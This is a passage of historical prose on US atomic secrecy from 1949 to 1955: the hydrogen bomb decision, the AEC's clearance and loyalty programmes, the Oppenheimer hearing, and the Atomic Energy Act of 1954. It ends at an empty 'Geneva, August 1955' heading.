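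Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, made the fullest case for the Super in a letter to Truman. McMahon thought the advisers contradicted themselves. If the Super could do no more than existing bombs, he saw no reason to single it out for objection, and if it was a wholly new kind of weapon, its military value must be decisive. He calculated that matching a Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 fission bombs. He argued that an attacker could use a few Supers on the largest industrial areas and save hundreds of fission bombs for the enemy's airfields, leaving the victim little to strike back with.

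The advisers' position was more consistent than McMahon acknowledged, because a weapon can be extraordinarily destructive and still have few suitable targets. McMahon himself put the areas of Moscow and Leningrad at only about 120 and 110 square miles, and he had to add oil fields, fleets and troop concentrations to fill out his list of targets. The commissioners had told Truman that by 1956 the Super might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than more fission bombs would. McMahon's stronger point was that some of the scientists who had rightly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb now suggested that a Soviet Super might be ten years away.

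The Joint Chiefs of Staff reached the same conclusion in *The United States Military Position* (1949). They called a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "intolerable" and expected the Soviet Union to go ahead whatever the United States did.

### From a television programme to Truman's decision

The public learned of the question by accident. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson, who had co-sponsored the May-Johnson bill and sat on the Joint Committee, appeared on television to attack people who wanted to give atomic secrets to the Russians. To illustrate his point, he revealed that American scientists wanted a bomb with "a thousand times the effect" of the wartime one. *What of the Night?* (Waithman, 1950), a British correspondent's account, describes how the *Washington Post* noticed the remark and published a story seventeen days after the broadcast. Truman summoned officials and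 ordered them to stop such leaks at once. The columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop pieced together the rest, and other reporters followed. Newspaper readers learned roughly how the bomb would work and how large an area it might destroy, but not the government's own arguments for and against it.

Truman gave the question to a special committee of Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and Lilienthal. They recommended finding out whether the bomb was feasible. They also asked whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decisions about stockpiling and using the weapon, and the National Security Council's *NSC 68* later quoted that passage. The General Advisory Committee had already given a good reason to think it would. If the government could find out whether the Super worked only by exploding one, it would have to build the weapon before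 deciding whether it wanted it.

The three men met Truman on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but the meeting lasted only a few minutes. As participants later told it, Truman asked whether the Russians could make the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that he had told the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the Super. The wording made the decision sound routine. His letter to Lilienthal that day, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), barred the release of any further official information about the project without his approval.

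Truman made the larger commitment six weeks after the January decision, when he ordered an all-out programme. Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying four days before the January decision. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the revelations about his spying definitely influenced the second order, whatever their effect on the first.

### Who wanted the debate in public

Some people on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate wanted less secrecy. The General Advisory Committee wanted the government to declassify enough to explain its policy. All five commissioners told Truman that public discussion was unavoidable and desirable, and that discussing the general principles would reveal no secrets. McMahon, one of the bomb's strongest supporters in Congress, urged Truman to take the whole matter to the American people and the United Nations. He thought the people of New York were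 entitled to know that a Soviet hydrogen bomb might arrive in their harbour aboard an innocent-looking merchant ship.

The Joint Chiefs wanted even the decision to be a military secret of the highest classification. Their memorandum gave no reason beyond the subject's importance to national security. A fuller case would be that an enemy could use any warning to speed up its own work or prepare countermeasures, and that a small group can decide quickly. This is a good argument for hiding designs and production schedules, but a weaker one for hiding the decision. McMahon pointed out that purchases of lithium, new reactors and the arrival of famous physicists at Los Alamos would alert Moscow anyway. The private deliberations took nearly four months, and Truman announced his decision the day he made it. A public debate over the same period would have delayed the work very little.

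Secrecy gave the advisers some freedom to state moral objections without facing public attacks, though the AEC later used Oppenheimer's advice against him. Secrecy also kept voters from weighing the advisers' views. Truman's short statement did not mention that the AEC's scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme or that most of the commissioners had recommended against developing the bomb. The government declassified nearly all of the advisers' report only in 1974.

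Most members of Congress had no part in the decision either. After Truman's announcement, the Joint Committee urged "utmost speed", while Scott Lucas, the Senate majority leader, prayed that the country would never have to use the bomb, according to the newspaper article *U.S. Scientists Work On a Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). McMahon then called for a national debate. He proposed cutting American military spending by two-thirds for five years and spending the savings, $10 billion a year, on peaceful atomic energy and higher living standards around the world. In return, other countries would have to accept arms cuts and effective atomic control.

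At a news conference on 9 February, reporters asked Truman whether he agreed with McMahon that the country needed such a debate (Truman, 1950). He referred them to a statement by Acheson, and one reporter observed that Acheson seemed to think otherwise. When pressed, Truman conceded that "Public discussion helps every situation". He also said he had no reason to change the 1946 American plan for international control, although the Soviet Union had rejected it.

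Nobody asked Moscow to consider a separate agreement on the Super. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building hydrogen bombs, and they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Secrecy is a poor explanation, because Dean and Strauss had proposed approaching Moscow in secret, without public debate. Truman and Acheson did not expect the Soviet Union to bargain in good faith. Public pressure might have made them test that belief, but they could have tested it without such pressure.

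### The burning of *Scientific American*

After the announcement, the AEC ordered its scientists not to discuss the technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb, even unclassified ones. It later withdrew the wording, but Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that the order apparently remained in force. The scientists who knew enough to correct newspaper mistakes therefore had to keep quiet.

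Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote an article for the April issue of *Scientific American* about the bomb's technical, moral and political aspects, and asked the country to reconsider Truman's decision. The AEC saw a draft that Bethe had circulated to colleagues and sent the magazine a telegram forbidding publication. By then, part of the issue had already been printed. Gerard Piel, the editor, asked what was wrong with the article. As the magazine later recounted, the AEC replied that any details could compromise national security. Norris Bradbury had foreseen the same difficulty with the Pennsylvania physicists' book.

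The AEC eventually agreed to publication with some deletions. On 20 March an AEC agent named Alvin Ryan supervised the burning of 3,000 printed copies and the melting of the article's four printing plates, according to Scientific American. One of the magazine's staff had suggested burning the copies because someone might piece shredded ones back together. Piel said some of the deleted statements had already appeared in print.

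Piel feared that someone at the AEC would leak the affair to congressional investigators and ruin his magazine, so he went to the *New York Times*, which put the story on its front page on 1 April. The publicity protected him from charges of endangering national security, though the FBI watched him more closely afterwards. Bethe's plea still reached readers, because the AEC had removed technical details but not his political argument. The censorship probably did more harm by discouraging lesser-known scientists, or more timid editors, from attempting articles at all. Robert Bacher, the first scientist to serve as an AEC commissioner, said in a talk that March that democracy depends on a citizen having "the information with which to make an intelligent decision" (quoted in *The Hell Bomb*).

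### Whether an open debate would have changed the result

An open debate would probably not have stopped the hydrogen bomb. Waithman found that nearly all Americans with a voice in newspapers and broadcasting supported Truman's decision, because they expected the Soviet Union to build the bomb anyway. Editorials are only a rough guide to what voters thought, and these appeared after the president had committed himself. But the Soviet atomic test had frightened the country, and news of Fuchs's spying broke within days of Truman's announcement, so opponents would have found restraint very hard to defend.

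They might have won a delay or an attempt at negotiation. York later tried to judge whether either would have been safe, once he could see how the two programmes had turned out. Both governments started high-priority work in late 1949 and early 1950. The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true Super in November 1955. York compared this record with two imagined histories in which the United States held back: the one he thought most probable and the worst he thought plausible. He concluded that even if the Soviet Union had got the Super first, the United States would have stayed safe because it would have had many fission bombs, including a 500-kiloton model some thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

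York thought the chance that American restraint would have prevented the superbomb was much less than even, but that the possible benefit justified a small risk. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, was more pessimistic. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and kept building.

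Sakharov's testimony seriously weakens the majority's hope of leading by example. It weakens Fermi and Rabi's plan less, because that plan did not rely on Soviet goodwill alone. Under their pledge, the United States could have continued its theoretical work and watched for a Soviet test, at the risk of getting the hydrogen bomb a year or more after the Soviet Union. York's estimate suggests that the country could have borne that risk, but York knew when the Soviet tests had taken place, which Truman could not have known. Strauss had told Truman that a Soviet programme might already be "well along to completion", and after the surprise of August 1949 nobody in Washington could confidently tell him otherwise.

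## Security clearances, loyalty investigations and spies, 1946–1954

The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could read the secret papers about it only because they held security clearances, which are official permission to see secret information. The AEC granted a clearance after the FBI had investigated the person, and could later revoke it. A weapons scientist who lost his clearance had to find other work. The system was meant to keep out spies, but the Soviet agents at Los Alamos had already finished spying and left when it began in 1947.

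### Who needed a clearance and what counted against them

The main clearance, called Q, covered the AEC's own staff and contractor employees who would see Restricted Data. At some sites, contractor employees with no access to secrets needed only a "security approval", which followed a simpler local check. People who had come from the Army's project could keep working while the FBI investigated them.

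In its report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) printed the criteria it had adopted in November 1950, which fell into two categories. Information in category A created a presumption that the person was a risk. This category included spying, belonging to an organisation that the attorney general had listed as subversive, lying on the security questionnaire, habitual drunkenness and uncured mental illness. Spying or membership by a husband or wife also counted against an applicant.

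Category B listed matters that officials had to weigh, such as a "sympathetic interest" in communism or fascism, friendly relations with Communist Party members, homosexuality, and refusal of wartime military service on grounds that were not clearly religious. Relatives in a hostile country counted if the applicant's own views seemed suspect. Officials could assume a close association with a suspect person if the applicant lived in the same house, visited often or communicated often "by any means", so regular letters to a Communist brother could count against a chemist.

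The AEC called the clearance decision an "over-all, common-sense judgment" and told officials to consider what the programme would lose without the applicant. But if a hearing board could not find that clearance was safe, it had to recommend refusal. Nobody had to prove that the applicant had done anything wrong, because the board was predicting what he might do.

### What an accused person could see and answer

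An employee whose FBI report raised doubts received a letter listing them in as much detail as the AEC thought security allowed. He had ten days to answer and ask for a hearing before a board of three people with Q clearances. He could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and get a free transcript, with any secrets cut out. The AEC told board members to avoid "the attitude of a prosecutor" and to make clear that the proceeding was an inquiry and not a trial.

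The board read FBI reports that the accused and his lawyer could not see. It could accept hearsay, and if he chose not to testify, it could hold that against him. It could ask for a hostile witness to appear, but according to the rules this might be impossible because sources were confidential. A man might have to explain his presence at a meeting in 1938 without learning who had reported it. If he lost, he could appeal to a review board. That board advised the AEC's general manager, who made the final decision.

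The FBI had reason to protect its sources, since neighbours and colleagues might not have talked if they had expected the suspect to hear about it, and its informers inside the Communist Party would have been useless once exposed. But it also collected worthless material that nobody outside the Bureau could challenge. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Ten* quotes a letter in Oppenheimer's FBI file that passed on "a very husky rumor" about remarks by a man called "OPPENHEIM".

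Until September 1950 the AEC offered hearings only to people already in the programme. A new applicant could not appeal against a refusal.

### The number refused

Between January 1947 and the end of 1950, the FBI investigated about 200,000 people for the AEC. The AEC looked further into some 2,300 of them and cleared about 700. The other 1,600, or 0.8 per cent of everyone investigated, either left before a decision or failed to get clearance. The AEC did not say how many fell into each group, or how many cases concerned politics rather than drink, dishonesty or crime.

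The total also leaves out people who dropped out earlier. Some local security offices had quietly told employers about an applicant's bad habits and asked whether they still wanted him. At the AEC's Pacific test site, security officials let some good workers without clearances finish their contracts but barred the contractor from rehiring them unless they obtained a full Q clearance. These workers lost their jobs without being formally refused clearance, so they never received charges they could answer.

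### Loyalty tests beyond the bomb

The federal government began checking its employees' politics before the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) existed. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) describes a 1939 law that barred members of groups advocating the overthrow of the government from federal jobs. In 1941 Congress gave the FBI $100,000 to look for such people. After several thousand complaints, departments dismissed 36 employees, and a committee of officials called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended".

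Truman extended loyalty checks to the whole civil service in March 1947, in Executive Order 9835. Each department set up loyalty boards, which could dismiss an employee if they found reasonable grounds to believe he was disloyal. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty. Eisenhower replaced the programme in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, under which a person's employment had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Department heads could now remove a clerk for drinking, indiscretion or homosexuality without suspecting disloyalty, much as the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse to clear a physicist.

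The armed forces made a similar change for workers in private industry. According to *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs* (Young 1965), the 1949 rule was to refuse a clearance if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a person's conduct met one of the listed criteria. From May 1953, officials refused a clearance unless access was clearly consistent with national security.

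William Greene, the general manager of an engineering company, lost his clearance in 1951 because he had associated with Communists in the 1940s and visited the Soviet embassy. He said the Communists were friends of his former wife and that he had gone to the embassy on business. Colleagues confirmed his account of the visits, the government called no witnesses, and a review board restored his clearance. In March 1953 the secretary of defense abolished that board, and in April the navy secretary revoked Greene's clearance again without a hearing. Greene had earned $18,000 a year, and the best job he could find afterwards paid $4,400. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1959, because neither Congress nor the president had authorised a procedure that kept him from confronting his accusers.

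Congressional investigators could do similar damage under fewer rules. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Condon had advised McMahon's committee on the Atomic Energy Act. The subcommittee quoted an FBI letter about his contact with a suspected spy, but left out a sentence saying there was no evidence that the contact involved spying. In July, after two FBI investigations, all five AEC commissioners declared that they had "no question whatever" about his loyalty, as Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948) reported. Condon left for industry in 1951, but in 1954 the Navy suspended a clearance he had just regained, and he gave up trying to keep it.

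Early in 1949 the commissioners also overruled their own security office to clear Frank Graham, president of the University of North Carolina and head of a nuclear research institute at Oak Ridge. The office had opposed his clearance because he had belonged to many suspected Communist fronts, about two dozen of them on the attorney general's list. The Harvard Crimson's *Standards for Security* noted that most of Graham's groups fought racial discrimination in the South and supported academic freedom. After the decision, columnists accused the commissioners of laxity.

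In May 1949 the press discovered that the AEC was paying for the studies of Hans Freistadt, an open Communist at the University of North Carolina who was working on general relativity. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1949) held hearings on whether the FBI should investigate every applicant for an AEC fellowship, and Senator Joseph O'Mahoney proposed an amendment requiring loyalty clearance. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out in its newsletter that fellows doing secret work already needed a full clearance. The amendment could therefore affect only those doing unclassified research, and it did not mention national security.

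Supporters could reply that taxpayers need not train scientists who might refuse to serve the country. They could add that fellows might later join secret projects, though the FBI would have checked them at that point anyway. Congress adopted the requirement, but the National Research Council, which chose the fellows, would not run the programme for open research on those terms, and the AEC cut it back. The tests continued after the dispute, and the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Investigation by the Civil Service Commission* (1953) dealt with whether that commission should take over investigating fellows from the FBI.

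### What the wartime spies passed on

The fear of spies had a real basis. Klaus Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. He began helping Soviet intelligence in 1941, soon after he started work on the British bomb project. In New York he passed on information about separating uranium isotopes by gaseous diffusion. At Los Alamos he had access to most of the theoretical work, and in June 1945 he delivered a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. Back in Britain, he kept passing secrets until 1949, including early ideas for the hydrogen bomb.

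Fuchs never went through an American investigation. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that the scientists it sent were reliable. The British security service had a report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a Communist, but it came from a German consulate under the Nazis, who routinely called their opponents Communists. The service checked him several times and let him keep working because he was useful and it had no proof against him.

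Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist, arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944 at eighteen, too young to have much of a past to investigate. That October he offered his services to Soviet intelligence in New York, and he later passed on the principle of implosion. Long afterwards, he said he had feared an American monopoly. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who had belonged to the Young Communist League, made parts for implosion experiments and gave sketches of them to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and to a courier. The Army had assigned him for his skill with machine tools, and its check did not keep him out. His drawings were crude, but they agreed with what Fuchs and Hall had reported.

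The Army missed even clearer warnings about George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked at Oak Ridge and at an Ohio plant that made polonium for the bomb's trigger. He had lived in the Soviet Union from 1932 until 1940.

The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists still had to check the stolen information, obtain uranium, build reactors and learn to handle plutonium. In 1951 the Joint Committee estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. David Holloway, a leading historian of that programme, put the gain at one to two years. The Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful design of its own in 1951, which supports the view that its scientists would have built a bomb without espionage before long.

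Codebreaking and confessions exposed Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall, and loyalty questionnaires played no part. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from wartime Soviet telegrams. His confession led the FBI to his courier, who led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass testified against the Rosenbergs. The same telegrams exposed Hall, but the government never charged him because he admitted nothing and it did not want to reveal in court that it could read the telegrams.

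### The case against Oppenheimer

The government always knew about Oppenheimer's left-wing past. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes it supported. In 1943 Army security officers opposed his clearance, but Groves ordered them to grant it because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". When the AEC reviewed the file in 1947, Groves wrote to it about him, and Patterson, by then secretary of war, expressed confidence in his character and loyalty. The commissioners let Oppenheimer keep his clearance.

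In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently left the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden based this mainly on old material in Oppenheimer's security file. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. Strauss, now the AEC's chairman, offered to let Oppenheimer quietly resign his consultancy, but Oppenheimer chose a hearing.

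Nichols, who had become the AEC's general manager, signed the letter of accusation on 23 December. Nearly all of its two dozen charges concerned Oppenheimer's associations before and during the war. The most serious was about Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told him in early 1943 of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had refused, but he waited months before reporting the approach, and then lied to a security officer to protect Chevalier. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continued to oppose it after Truman's decision.

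From the start of 1954 the FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephones in Princeton. An agent asked whether the tap should continue, since it was picking up Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and headquarters told the agent to carry on. The FBI sent the reports to Strauss, who told the bureau how useful it was to know Oppenheimer's plans in advance.

The hearing began on 12 April before Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. They had already spent a week reading FBI files with Roger Robb, the lawyer who would present the case against Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked to join them, and they refused. Garrison had no clearance, so he had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. Robb questioned Oppenheimer about the Chevalier affair using the transcript of a secret 1943 recording, and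 Oppenheimer admitted that he had told a "cock-and-bull story".

According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer's defence was that he had been a fellow traveller from late 1936 until around 1942 and had served his government loyally since. Many of his wartime superiors testified for him. Groves did too, but conceded under questioning that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the rules of 1954. Teller said he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands.

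Gray and Morgan found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but they still voted against him. According to the documents that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published with its decision, they could not find his reinstatement "clearly consistent with the security interests of the United States". They cited his disregard for security rules, his lack of candour and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, where his lack of enthusiasm had troubled them. Evans dissented because the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on mostly the same evidence and, in his view, Oppenheimer was surely less of a risk by 1954.

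Garrison skipped the review board because Oppenheimer's contract was about to expire, and asked the commissioners to decide quickly. Nichols sent them a recommendation that Garrison never got to see. It put much more weight on the Chevalier story than Nichols's original letter had. On 29 June the commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer. The majority dropped the hydrogen bomb charge and relied on defects of character and continuing associations. Smyth, who dissented, found no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret.

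On 16 December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's powers, cancelled the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she did so because the process was flawed and broke the AEC's own regulations, and because evidence of bias had since come to light. The 1950 rules support her reasons well. They barred anyone who had prejudged a case from the board, and they required an inquiry, but the AEC ran something close to a prosecution. Her order did not settle whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance under a fair procedure.

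Whether Oppenheimer should have lost his clearance is a harder question than his admirers usually admit. He had lied to a security officer about an attempt at espionage, and an ordinary employee who did so would probably have lost his clearance. But the government had known about the lie for a decade and had kept asking for his advice. Notes from Soviet intelligence files, which researchers obtained after the Cold War, indicate that Soviet officers hoped to recruit him and failed.

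### Whether the clearances were worth their cost

Historians know of no spy comparable to Fuchs inside the AEC's laboratories between 1947 and 1954. The clearance system may be part of the reason. Its criteria would have flagged Fuchs's party membership, Greenglass's youth group and Koval's eight years in the Soviet Union, though they would probably have missed Hall. The wartime spies had mostly acted from political conviction, so questions about communism made more sense than questions about drink or sex.

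The record of these years is not enough to separate the effect of clearances from the effects of two other changes that happened at the same time. Two defectors exposed Soviet networks in North America in late 1945, and Moscow suspended much of its spying there. Americans who had seen the Soviet Union as an ally in 1944 also had less reason to help it once it became an adversary.

A rough calculation suggests that the AEC lost more than 600 people for each spy it kept out, even if it stopped every one. If six spies worked among the half a million people who passed through the Manhattan Project, the same rate would put two or three among the 200,000 people investigated by 1950. Some spies may never have been discovered, and the AEC had ordinary reasons to refuse some of the 1,600. A single spy like Fuchs could also do enough harm to justify many mistaken refusals. But the figures make it likely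 that almost everyone the AEC turned away for political associations was harmless, and they strengthen the case for letting the accused see the evidence.

The amount of talent the system drove away is harder to measure, because people who never applied do not appear in the AEC's statistics. Most employees passed without trouble, and the weapons laboratories kept working. In *Security, Loyalty, and Science*, based on two years of research and many interviews, Gellhorn asked whether "fear of the smear" discouraged scientists from public service. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist, lost his university post in 1949 after he hid and then admitted his former party membership, and he spent most of the next decade raising cattle.

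The damage to dissent is clearer, because Nichols had listed advice on government policy among the charges. The commissioners said they gave this advice no weight, but by then every scientist who advised the government could read the letter of accusation in the newspapers. Hundreds of staff at Los Alamos signed a protest. The AEC gained very little protection. Isidor Rabi had told the hearing that if the AEC did not want to consult Oppenheimer, "you don't consult him, period". The commissioners could have let Oppenheimer's contract lapse, since it was due to expire on 30 June 1954, the day after they voted.

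## The cost to science and industry, and the opening of 1954–1955

Secrecy mainly burdened research. A scientist with a Q clearance could read secret reports but could not teach from them. The AEC's ownership of materials and plants mainly burdened industry, since an electricity company could not own a reactor or its fuel. Congress and the AEC loosened both the secrecy and the ownership rules in 1954 and 1955, after the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs.

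### Research inside the fence

During the war, compartmentalisation had kept people working on related problems from helping one another. Quist reports that Ross Gunn, who was enriching uranium at the Naval Research Laboratory, asked for information about the Manhattan Project's work and apparently never got any. The secretary of the National Defense Research Committee, which had introduced compartmentalisation, later admitted that the policy had probably gone too far. He wrote that separate programmes often had parts in common, and that exchanging information on those parts would have saved time and manpower.

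Secrecy also kept out people who might have noticed mistakes. At one Oak Ridge plant, workers handled solutions of highly enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one place. Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the plant had learned of this danger only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. His story may be exaggerated, since Quist later heard that the staff had already allowed for the danger and that measurements showed their original equipment was safe. Even so, someone from Los Alamos checked their precautions only by luck.

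The AEC reduced duplication among its own laboratories by sending secret reports to standard lists of recipients. Its rules were harder on people who wanted to publish. In March 1947 it told reviewers that for certain topics, a recent release abroad did not authorize release at home, so an American could be forbidden to publish information already released in another country. Under 1952 rules, a university could begin some projects openly even though they might produce Restricted Data, so a professor could start work with his students and find halfway through that he could not publish it. The AEC's scientific advisers complained about slow progress on reactors, difficulty attracting qualified people and the harm done by secrecy, according to an archive summary, Nonproarchive's *Pages 3-6 from Box 175* (2023).

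Outside engineers could not even do the basic arithmetic of a reactor properly until officials released the main constants for uranium, which Physics Today printed in 1951. In natural uranium, the chance that a slow neutron causes fission was 3.9 barns, and the chance that the uranium absorbs it without fission was 3.3. Each fission released about 2.5 new neutrons. For every slow neutron absorbed in the uranium, the number of new ones was therefore

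2.5 × 3.9 / (3.9 + 3.3) ≈ 1.35.

Of these 1.35 neutrons, one must be absorbed in uranium again to keep the reaction going. That leaves about 0.35 that can be lost in the moderator, the coolant and the metal parts, or through the walls. With a ten per cent error in the 1.35, this margin could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. An engineer could not sensibly choose materials with that much uncertainty.

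### What companies could not own or see

The 1946 Act had abolished patents on ways of making fissile material, so anyone who invented a better method could only ask the AEC for an award. In 1948 the government was spending nearly $700 million a year on atomic energy, yet according to TIME the major corporations were not putting "one red cent" of their research budgets into it. Industry was already heavily involved as a contractor, but two companies, General Electric and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, held almost half of the AEC's contracts with major firms by value.

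The AEC asked a committee of businessmen, chaired by James Parker, president of the Detroit Edison electricity company, to explain this lack of interest. The committee reported in December 1948 that the AEC kept too much secret, and that businessmen often did not know how or where to get even basic information. An engineer could not tell which atomic processes his firm might use or improve without seeing them. One member, Isaac Harter of the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, had seen an atomic process that gave him an idea for refining his company's method of casting steel. The committee also complained that the AEC's contracts were vague and that its scientists wanted to supervise engineers who were used to working independently. Arguments between the AEC and its contractors had repeatedly delayed a reactor at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago.

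An AEC employee retorted that industry was "drooling" to get hold of atomic processes. The committee was an interested party, but it also conceded that commercial openings were more limited than in other fields.

Representatives of engineering societies and the business press searched the AEC's classified patents and studied the magnetic method of separating isotopes. They found no "huge amount" of secret information useful to industry, though they did list some valuable items, according to Physics Today's *AEC Group Reports* (1951). Physics Today's *AEC News* (1949) reported that only five per cent of the 2,000 or more papers the AEC had declassified by late 1949 dealt with industrial technology. The AEC attributed this to scientists having pressed for releases much harder than engineers had.

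In 1951 the AEC began letting selected companies study reactors from the inside. Physics Today's *AEC News* (1951) reported that the AEC negotiated with four groups, including one made up of Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison, and then postponed all other proposals because its experts and laboratories were too busy. The government had gathered most of the people who understood reactors into its own programme and could spare few of them to teach anyone else. By December 1954 there were eighteen study groups.

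### What the release figures show

The AEC's document counts are the most direct measure of how much it withheld. From April 1955 to February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers at Oak Ridge reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might help commercial development. By Quist's figures, they declassified 10,916 (35 per cent) and downgraded another 8,574 to Confidential, the lowest grade. In 1957 about 80 reviewers examined a further 18,677 and declassified 49 per cent. The next year the AEC began reviewing former contractors' files and released about 4,500 of the first 5,500 documents.

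These figures show that the AEC had thousands of documents it could safely release by its own later standards. They do not show that it was wrong to withhold them earlier, because it relaxed its rules just before each of the two large reviews. The percentages are also not representative of all its secrets, since officials chose the reports for their likely commercial interest. And we cannot infer from the number of documents what anyone would have invented after reading them.

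The backlog itself became a security problem. Between 1971 and 1978, reviewers examined about 2.8 million documents and declassified just over half. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or about 470 per person per day. The Department of Energy later estimated that one to three per cent of the programme's releases were mistakes, some involving weapon designs.

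### Evidence from wartime patents

Economists have better data on ordinary inventions that the government made secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a law of July 1940 that let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. Recipients could not appeal and risked two years in prison. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, covering about one in 25 patents filed during the war, on subjects such as radar, codes and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

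Using government archives, Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so a direct comparison with open patents would have been misleading. But the orders had all ended at about the same time, so an invention filed in 1940 had usually been secret for years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same technical class and year, then checked whether it was wider for earlier filings. As a further check, he looked at patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

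Long secrecy reduced later invention. Among firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the differences among open patents. Patents that officials had considered and left open showed no such pattern. Firms that had received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms and those without government research contracts. The chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues included almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, compared with about ten per cent of terms from other patents. The secrecy orders also worked as intended, as new terms from the secret patents became more common in books only from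 1945.

Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept them secret after the war. His results therefore cannot measure the loss in atomic energy, which could have been larger or smaller. He found no effect on citations for firms with research contracts, which could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The AEC's contractors were in a similar position, so they may have lost little. Firms outside the programme had no legal market for fissile material, so secrecy could not have deprived them of one. On the other hand, atomic secrecy lasted much longer than the wartime orders. Gross also could not be sure whether firms had stopped inventing or had only stopped applying for patents.

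### Atoms for Peace and the Act of 1954

On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers should contribute uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would use them for medicine, agriculture and electricity. This "Atoms for Peace" proposal led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and reversed American policy on sharing nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping a country build reactors would help it build bombs. Eisenhower wanted to offer that help and rely on inspections and promises to prevent misuse.

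The AEC's commissioners also asked Congress to change domestic law. In testimony reported by TIME, they warned that "continuance of complete Government dominance" could change American society as much as nuclear power could.

Eisenhower signed the new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954. Companies could now own and run reactors under an AEC licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Inventors could patent anything except weapons, but the AEC could make the holders of important early patents license them to competitors. Congress kept Restricted Data secret from the moment it was created but relaxed the severe test for releasing it. The AEC could now publish information if doing so posed no "undue risk" to the country's security, which let officials accept a small danger in return for a large benefit. The AEC also had to review its secrets continuously.

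The Act did not expressly let companies see Restricted Data for business purposes, so the AEC used its administrative powers to create access permits in April 1955. A permit holder with a clearance could see secret information on civilian uses that was relevant to his trade. For Confidential reports, he needed only the new L clearance, which required a check of government files but no full investigation. By June 1956 the AEC had issued 912 permits (Atomic Energy Commission (1956)).

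The US government was also willing to supply fuel. In February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 40,000 kilograms of uranium-235, worth about a billion dollars, half for American reactors and half for friendly countries.

### Geneva, August 1955

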